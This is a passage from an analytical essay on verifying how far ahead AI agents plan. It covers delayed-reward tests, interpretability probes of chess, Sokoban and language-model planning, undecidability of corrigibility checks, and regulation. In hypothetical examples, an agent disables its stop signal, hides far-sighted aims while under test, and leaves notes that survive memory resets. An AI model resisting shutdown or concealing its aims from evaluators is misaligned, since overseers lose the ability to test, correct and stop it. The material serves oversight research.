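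Crafter is a less artificial example. To collect a diamond, the player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires iron, a crafting table and a furnace. None of Paglieri and colleagues' agents collected a diamond on their own. The trained agent succeeded after about 20 attempts when a person wrote its plans, which included looking for iron in the east and putting the furnace near the crafting table. It followed these plans more reliably than versions that hadn't gone through reinforcement learning. Its training counted later rewards, so it wasn't myopic, but the result shows that an agent can carry out a long series of steps toward a later reward that it wouldn't have managed to plan itself.

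### Competitive pressure

Developers have a growing incentive to build agents that handle long jobs. On METR's original plot, the length of task that models complete half the time doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update, which adds much longer tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

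The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the estimated task lengths 2.3 times too high or too low. For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

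The same proportional increase in the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

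A company that keeps its agents to short tasks gives up more potential work as these figures rise. But a long task doesn't necessarily require an agent with a long span of concern. Chen and colleagues report in *The Horizon Gap* that the same model can complete longer tasks in a better harness, which can save results, summarise earlier work and retry failed steps. How much of this ability comes from the model rather than the harness is still an open question.

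### Building long tasks from short ones

Suppose an engineer divides a 27-hour task into 54 half-hour subtasks and gives each to an agent that cares only about that subtask. If every subtask has to succeed and nobody repairs mistakes, a 50% chance of finishing the whole job requires a success rate per subtask of

$$0.5^{1/54} \approx 98.7\%$$

If each subtask had a 90% chance of success, the chance of finishing would be only about 0.3%. If the engineer catches every failure and lets the agent try once more, 99% of subtasks succeed and the chance of finishing rises to 58%. If the engineer catches only 80% of failures, that chance is 22%. So dividing up the work can make up for a short span of concern if someone can tell whether each piece is right.

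If the engineer spends ten minutes defining and checking each subtask, that adds up to nine hours, a third of the time a skilled person would need for the whole job. If task lengths keep doubling every four months, they will grow eightfold in a year, and an engineer still using half-hour subtasks would spend 72 hours on a 216-hour task. A competitor whose agent takes on the whole job could avoid most of that work. The engineer could use longer subtasks as models improve, but each agent would then have more to gain within its subtask by resisting a stop.

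Some jobs are harder to divide because nobody can tell whether a piece is useful until much later. Someone who has done many migrations can see that a copying tool is worth ten steps, but it is much harder to judge whether a week of research on an unfamiliar problem was worthwhile. An agent that aims for the final result can change how the job is divided as it learns more, while agents that each aim only to complete one piece depend on somebody else to notice when the pieces will no longer produce that result.

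So far, models are also weaker at work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. According to the same report, reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

A short training horizon may reduce performance least in work where results are slow to appear. If a project takes a year to show results, developers can't easily use those results to reinforce the choices that led to them. They have to rely on someone's judgement of each choice, much as they would when training on one step at a time. In coding and mathematics, automatic checks can score a long attempt as soon as it ends, so ignoring later rewards sacrifices more performance.

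## Verifying how far ahead an agent plans

A developer who accepts the loss in performance and builds a short-sighted agent still has to convince other people that it is short-sighted. An inspector with the right records can check how often an agent replans and how its developers trained it. It is much harder to check how far ahead a neural network plans, or how much weight it gives to later outcomes.

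### What a verifier would have to establish

The harness records when the model received new input and when each command ran. If thirty commands ran between two inputs, the commitment length $k$ was at least 30. If only one ran between each pair of inputs, the agent could have reconsidered after every command, but it may still have been following an old plan. To test this, an engineer can change the result of one command, for example by making a batch fail, and see whether the next command changes.

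The training horizon $T$ describes how the agent was trained, so the evidence for it is in the training code and records. An inspector needs the records for every stage, because developers may have rewarded the model for whole tasks before training it on one step at a time. The outer-loop experiments also showed that selecting among agents can favour long-range behaviour even when $T = 1$.

If a program searches explicitly, as a chess engine does, its lookahead depth, $n$, is written in the source code. But a neural network may learn to consider later steps without anyone setting a depth. Similarly, anyone can read the span of concern, $H$, in the objective of Holtman's agent, but a trained network acts on whatever it has learned.

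| Quantity | What a verifier has to establish | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ | The agent reconsiders its plan at least every $k$ steps. | Logs, and tests that change an observation |
| $n$ | The agent doesn't consider anything beyond $n$ steps, either in an explicit search or inside a network. | Source code for a search, but only indirect tests for a network |
| $H$ | Nothing beyond $H$ steps matters to the agent's goal. | Source code for an explicit objective, but only indirect tests for a network |
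| $T$ | No reward from more than $T-1$ steps later reinforced an action at any stage. | Training code and records |

### Why actions alone can't settle it

Suppose an inspector has a complete record of the migrating agent's work. The agent made a backup, copied the batches, disabled its stop signal and switched the website over. It looks like an agent that wanted to finish the job. But if $\pi(s)$ is the action it takes in state $s$, the inspector can also write down a one-step goal that explains everything it did:

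$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent with this reward behaves exactly like the one in the record whether $\gamma = 0$ or $\gamma = 0.9$, because following $\pi$ earns the maximum reward at every step. This works for any policy, so no record of actions, however long, can determine an agent's span of concern.

A reward that just lists the agent's own actions is contrived, but the same problem comes up with realistic goals. An approval-directed agent makes a backup because the engineer will rate that action highly, and a far-sighted agent makes one because it may need the backup next week. A chatbot that answers every question well may care only about the present answer, or it may want people to keep using it for years.

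An inspector can learn more by assuming something about what the agent values, but the conclusion may be wrong if the assumption is. For example, if the agent values rewards at face value, discounts them by a constant factor of $\gamma$ per step, and prefers 100 in ten steps to 40 now, then $100\gamma^{10}$ is at least 40, so $\gamma$ is at least about 0.91.

It can also be hard to tell an agent that doesn't care about the future from one that fails to foresee it. The migrating agent may decline to spend ten steps writing a faster copying tool because it doesn't care about results that far ahead, or because it hasn't realised that the tool would help. To find out which, the inspector can tell it exactly how much time the tool would save. If it then writes the tool, it probably hadn't foreseen the benefit.

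### Testing with delayed rewards

Some early tests of language models relied on the text that models produced. In 2022, researchers gave models questionnaires with questions such as whether they would prefer a smaller reward now or a larger one later. Others tested whether a model would pick an unlikely next word to make the following text easier to predict. These tests are mostly of historical interest now that agents carry out long jobs and an inspector can observe what they do.

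A better test is to give the agent a choice that affects its task and vary only the delay. Suppose the agent can give up a reward of 1 now to gain a reward of 20 after $d$ steps. With a constant discount factor $\gamma$, it accepts when $20\gamma^d > 1$.

| Delay, $d$ | Agent accepts if $\gamma$ is above |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.97 |

An agent that accepts the later reward at a delay of ten steps but refuses it at fifty has a discount factor between 0.74 and 0.94, if the assumptions hold and the agent believes the reward will arrive. To test for resistance to shutdown, the inspector could vary how long the agent must wait to benefit from blocking a stop, while keeping the effort of blocking it the same.

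To test whether an agent is concerned with anything beyond the current episode, an inspector can let one episode affect the next. A simple version is Krueger and colleagues' game, in which cooperating loses reward now but gains more at the next step. Suppose each day of the migrating agent's work is a separate episode, and tidying its scripts takes a little time today but saves more tomorrow. The inspector could run some agents on a machine that keeps its files overnight and others on one they know will be wiped. If both groups tidy equally often, they may just have a habit of tidying. If agents tidy more when the files will survive, they are probably responding to tomorrow's benefit, although they might also expect today's grader to favour tidying.

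A far-sighted agent may hide its long-range aims during a test. Suppose disabling the stop signal gains the agent 20 in real use, but if it is in a test, its developers will notice and retrain it, which it counts as a loss of 100. If it thinks the probability of a test is $p$, it leaves the signal alone when

$$20(1-p) < 100p$$

That is true whenever $p$ is above about 17%. This is a realistic worry, because Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered whether it was being evaluated in the UK AI Security Institute's test. An agent with $H = 1$ has no reason to hide anything to gain a benefit next month. Giving up reward for a distant benefit during a test is therefore fairly strong evidence that an agent is far-sighted, but passing the test is weak evidence that it is short-sighted, especially if the agent is capable.

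Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If an agent never makes such a sacrifice in 1,000 independent tests, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, the agent would have about a 95% chance of making at least one sacrifice in the next 1,000 opportunities.

### Estimating depth from moves

Psychologists estimate how far ahead people plan in games by writing planning programs that search to different depths. They calculate how likely each program would be to choose a player's moves and see which fits best. If a deep planner gives each move a probability of 0.6 and a shallow one gives it 0.5, then a sequence of twenty moves is $1.2^{20} \approx 38$ times as likely under the deep planner. Positions where both planners would make the same move don't help distinguish them.

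One widely used model simulates people playing four-in-a-row. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* uses it to study patients with brain damage. The paper explains that the model scores positions by simple features, such as two pieces in a row with empty squares around them, and explores the most promising moves first. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) uses a version based on people who had played for hours, and reports that this version's setting corresponds to a search about five moves deep.

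How far ahead people plan varies with the problem, though. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared planners with depths from 1 to 8 on puzzles in which people collected gems. For each group of puzzles, the planner that best matched people's initial plans had the minimum depth needed to solve those puzzles. An agent that plans two steps ahead on an easy test may therefore plan much further ahead on a harder job.

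Models with different planning depths can also fit the same behaviour similarly well. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* found that, in games people hadn't seen before, a depth-1 model matched human play slightly better than a depth-3 model, and that the difference largely disappeared towards the end of a game.

A more basic problem is that the estimated depth depends on how the researcher assumes the player scores positions. The balancing robot in the earlier example pushed as hard with a four-step search as it did with a one-step search that used the right terminal value, so someone who watched only its pushes could not tell which search it was using.

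Language models that write out their reasoning give researchers more evidence of how far ahead they plan. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the moves models considered in a two-player board game. It measured depth as the longest sequence of alternating moves a model simulated, and breadth as the number of first moves the model considered. The models searched less deeply than people. Models that put more effort into planning won more often, mainly because they considered more first moves.

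"Myopic" in that title refers to a small $n$. A model that looks two moves ahead can still be trying to win the game. The search trees also leave out any planning the model doesn't write down, and this omission is becoming more important as models get better at solving problems without written working.

### Lookahead inside chess and Sokoban networks

Researchers can also look for plans inside a network. They can train a probe, a small program that predicts, for example, a future move from the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that move. To find out whether the network uses this information, researchers change the activations and see whether its output changes.

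In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the neural network that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They turned off the program's usual search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass. They picked about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

A probe was 92% accurate at predicting the player's best move after the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues then took the square where that later move would end and replaced its activations with those from a slightly different position. On average, this was enough to reduce a 50% probability of the correct first move to 13%. Changing the activations for other squares usually had much less effect, except for squares directly involved in the first move or in the difference between the two positions.

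Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves. The signal for the seventh move, which is the player's fourth decision, was weak but detectable, and Cruz thinks this depth is near the network's limit. The results varied a lot with the type of position, so a single number for $n$ would be misleading here too.

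An inspector who judges the network only by its moves can underestimate how far ahead it looks. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found puzzles where the correct move appeared in the middle of the network's computation but a later stage replaced it with a safer one. The lookahead worked normally in these puzzles. When the researchers reduced the network's preference for safe play, it recovered the correct move in 71.7% of them.

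The evidence from Sokoban is clearer. In this puzzle the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the first evidence from inside a network that an agent can learn to plan without being given an explicit model for simulating its actions.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that such a network stores its plan in a form people can read. Some of its internal grids match the layout of the board, and high values in them mark squares from which a box will move in a particular direction. Short-term grids predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term grids predict later moves through the end of the episode.

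Erasing what the 59 planning grids had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles solved by about 58 percentage points. Doing the same to the other 37 grids reduced it by about 10 points. Editing the grids for box movements changed the agent's action 86% of the time. The researchers found similar structures in four other networks trained separately.

The small board, the simple actions and a network layout that matches the game make conditions unusually favorable for inspection. Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 grids.

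### Planned rhymes and other plans in language models

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. They gave it a couplet's first line, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) recounts that features for "rabbit" and "habit" (patterns of activity that correspond to these concepts) were already active at the line break, six tokens before the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

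*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes two further results from the same research. When the Anthropic team inserted a planned word into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But the team found features for planned words in only about half the poems it examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the method misses some of its plans.

Tests of other models have given mixed results. Nainani and colleagues gave the same couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and found no evidence that it planned the rhyme. On programming problems, it planned in some places and not in others. In one problem, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry. As it wrote a comma, features were active for the "1" that it would write eight tokens later to select that item. When the researchers suppressed these features, it closed the bracket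 instead of writing the comma, and got the problem wrong.

Predicting a model's later words from its activations isn't enough to show planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many future numbers, but the model needs no plan to write them. They therefore require that a plan both cause the model to write the later word and change the words leading up to it so that it fits.

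In one test, a model has to complete a sentence about someone who handles financial records. If it plans to write "accountant", it should first write "an". Of the Qwen-3 models examined in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" when it was needed. Suppressing the features for the planned word made the model worse at this.

The same models planned much less in couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the opening line often changed the final rhyme in the larger models, but the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't fit it any better than the original words did.

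Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested larger models from three families. At the line break, a probe could often predict a rhyme on average eight tokens away, and could do so more easily in bigger models. They replaced the activations at the line break with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept referring back to the last word of the opening line.

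Other researchers find planning to be more widespread. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports some evidence of it in even the smallest models tested, and stronger evidence in larger models and those trained to follow instructions. The findings differ partly because researchers define planning differently and look for it in different parts of the text.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed a model's activations into a small set of codes and measured how much the codes before an answer revealed about the codes later in it. On tasks that needed a longer plan, the early codes contained information about later parts of the answer. On tasks that depended on local grammar, the early codes mostly contained information about the next token. They used the measure only to compare cases, because its absolute value depends on choices such as the number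 of codes.

These distances are in tokens, and a single command in the migration may be dozens of tokens long. All the language-model plans described here would fit within one step, so an engineer can't infer from them whether an agent is considering what it will do next week. The open models are also small by the standards of late 2026. Larger models generally planned more in these studies, so we should expect current models to plan more than these did.

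### Why a plan is easier to find than to rule out

One convincing example is enough to show that a network plans, but to show that it doesn't, an inspector has to rule out every form a plan could take in every situation that matters. Gemma-2-2B, the model that Nainani and colleagues studied, has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each. Over 100 tokens, the inspector would have about 42 million feature values to check, not counting combinations of features that could encode a plan together.

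The method also determines what researchers can find. Nainani and colleagues count something as a plan only if suppressing it changes the next token. This test makes sense for a rhyme that affects the words before it. But if the migrating agent intends to keep an administrator account after the switchover, that intention may not affect today's commands. Hanna and Ameisen likewise point out that a hidden goal may not produce any single revealing word that an inspector could trace back to its cause.

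Jacopin's experiments show how hard a negative result is to interpret. Jacopin tried to reproduce the rhyme result in four small open models and found no sign of a plan at the line break. Adding a feature there strongly affected the next word but did not change the rhyme. However, Jacopin had searched for features that directly promote particular words, and this method could miss a plan stored in another form.

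Jacopin therefore replaced everything the model had computed at the line break with the corresponding values from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This makes it unlikely that these models store much of a rhyme plan at that point in the text. The result doesn't rule out a plan elsewhere, on another task, or in a larger model, and Jacopin doesn't claim that it refutes Anthropic's finding.

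Measuring $H$ from a network's internals is harder still. A network can represent next week's switchover without planning for it. A myopic imitator, for example, would represent the switchover if the person it imitates was thinking about it. Researchers could change the network's prediction of what happens next week and see whether its present action changes. But an approval-directed agent's action might also change, because it would expect the engineer to rate the action differently. To rule this out, researchers would have to find both the prediction and the expected rating inside the network, then change the prediction without changing the rating. This is much harder than finding a planned rhyme.

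### What no general test can decide

Verification also has a mathematical limit. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) designs an agent that prioritizes deferring to people and keeping its off switch working over its task, then considers what could be guaranteed if an attacker rewrote that agent. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility.

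The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Now suppose someone modifies the migrating agent in the following way:

1. At every step, it runs one more step of some program $P$ in the background.
2. If $P$ hasn't finished, the agent obeys the engineer.
3. If $P$ finishes, the agent disables its stop signal.

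The agent misbehaves if and only if the program $P$ eventually stops. A perfect test for misbehaviour would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument applies to planning, since an attacker could make the agent start pursuing a distant goal when $P$ stops.

Nayebi also proves that the problem remains even if the inspector has help from an oversight method of any fixed power, including proposals in which AI systems debate each other in front of a judge.

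These results concern a test that works on every possible agent, so they don't rule out verifying a particular one. An engineer can check a fixed script of twenty commands by reading it, and a designer can build an agent in a restricted form that is easier to analyse.

Verification is also possible over a limited number of steps. Nayebi writes the number of steps an inspector examines as $H$, but we will call it $M$ because it is unrelated to the span of concern. Nayebi proves that a randomised algorithm can efficiently check whether an agent might violate corrigibility within $M$ steps, as long as $M$ isn't too large relative to the description of the agent and its environment. The developer can prove the result to an inspector without revealing the model's weights or users' data.

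A certificate for $M$ steps doesn't cover step $M+1$. If $P$ takes 1,001 steps to finish, the modified agent passes a 1,000-step check and then disables its stop signal. An inspector who checks by running the agent can also miss rare failures. The environment in the check has to match the real one. For a database migration, that includes customers, other software and the engineer.

### Limits that don't depend on reading the agent's mind

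An engineer can instead limit what the agent can do and verify the limit. For example, if the agent stops after 1,000 steps, a 1,000-step certificate covers its whole run.

| Limit | What an inspector can check | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum search depth | The setting in the search program | Look further ahead inside a neural network, or use a terminal value that reflects the distant future |
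| Memory reset between sessions | That each session starts with only approved files | Make the same long plan again, or leave notes somewhere that the reset doesn't reach |
| Fixed running time | That the agent's program and everything it started have ended | Make lasting changes before it stops |

Jenner and colleagues turned off search completely in the chess engine Leela, and its neural network still looked ahead. Capping the search depth $n$ therefore limits how far an agent looks ahead only if the rest of the agent is simple enough to inspect.

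Memory resets work best against plans that depend on something the agent learned earlier. If an agent discovers an unprotected administrator account in one session, it may not know about it in the next. But copies of the same model in the same situation tend to reach the same conclusions, so a far-sighted agent that sees a reason to disable its stop signal today will probably see it again tomorrow, even with no memory of today. An agent can also leave messages in places it normally writes to, such as code comments or a field in the new database, so the inspector has to know every place the agent can write.

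If the agent has a fixed running time, the inspector can list the programs it started and confirm that none is still running. They also have to look for scheduled jobs, new accounts and requests to outside services. BoMAI's sealed room would make this check unnecessary during an episode, but an agent that migrates a live database can't work in one.

An inspector can check these limits without understanding the network, and they reduce what an agent can accomplish with a long-term plan. They don't show what the agent cares about, since an agent that stops after an hour may have spent that hour preparing for something next year.

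### Regulating long-term planning agents

In 2024, Michael Cohen, one of BoMAI's designers, and four colleagues proposed in the *Science* article *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that regulators treat long-range planning as a reason for special control. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a goal better over a long period. This includes agents trained by reinforcement learning over long horizons, even if the program never explicitly writes a plan.

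Cohen and colleagues argue that developers can't safely test sufficiently capable agents of this kind. An agent that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over, and a test realistic enough to fool it may give it a chance to do harm. The researchers therefore propose that governments prohibit developers from building these agents and control the resources needed to build them.

The definition depends on what developers designed the algorithm to do, so an inspector could check the training objective, the discount factor, the episode length and how much computing power the developer used, without having to measure $H$ inside a network.

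A regulator would still have to define "long" in terms of time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps. That is less than seven minutes for an agent that takes 5.8 seconds per step, but more than two months for one that makes one business decision a day. A fast agent might also do in seven minutes what would take a person weeks, so a limit in hours could miss some dangerous agents.

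The definition could also miss agents that learn long-range behaviour in other ways. A language model trained to imitate people may pick up their long-term aims. MONA sets $T = 1$, but its overseer can reward steps towards a goal years away. Anyone who can run a model with a short training horizon can also put it in a harness that stores notes and prompts it to work on a year-long project. Regulators would have to inspect how companies use models, as well as how developers train them, to catch that last case.

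But the definition might cover a lot of ordinary commercial work. Developers already train some agents over long horizons, for example on command-line tasks. Whether the ban applied to them would depend mainly on where regulators set the threshold for "sufficiently capable".

Inspectors would also need to know that the training records were genuine. If a developer saved the model's weights at regular intervals, an inspector could rerun a short stretch of training from one saved version and check whether the result was close to the next. A developer who had trained with $T = 50$ and reported $T = 1$ would probably fail this check. The check wouldn't reveal further training after the last saved version, so the inspector would also have to compare that version with the model the developer runs.
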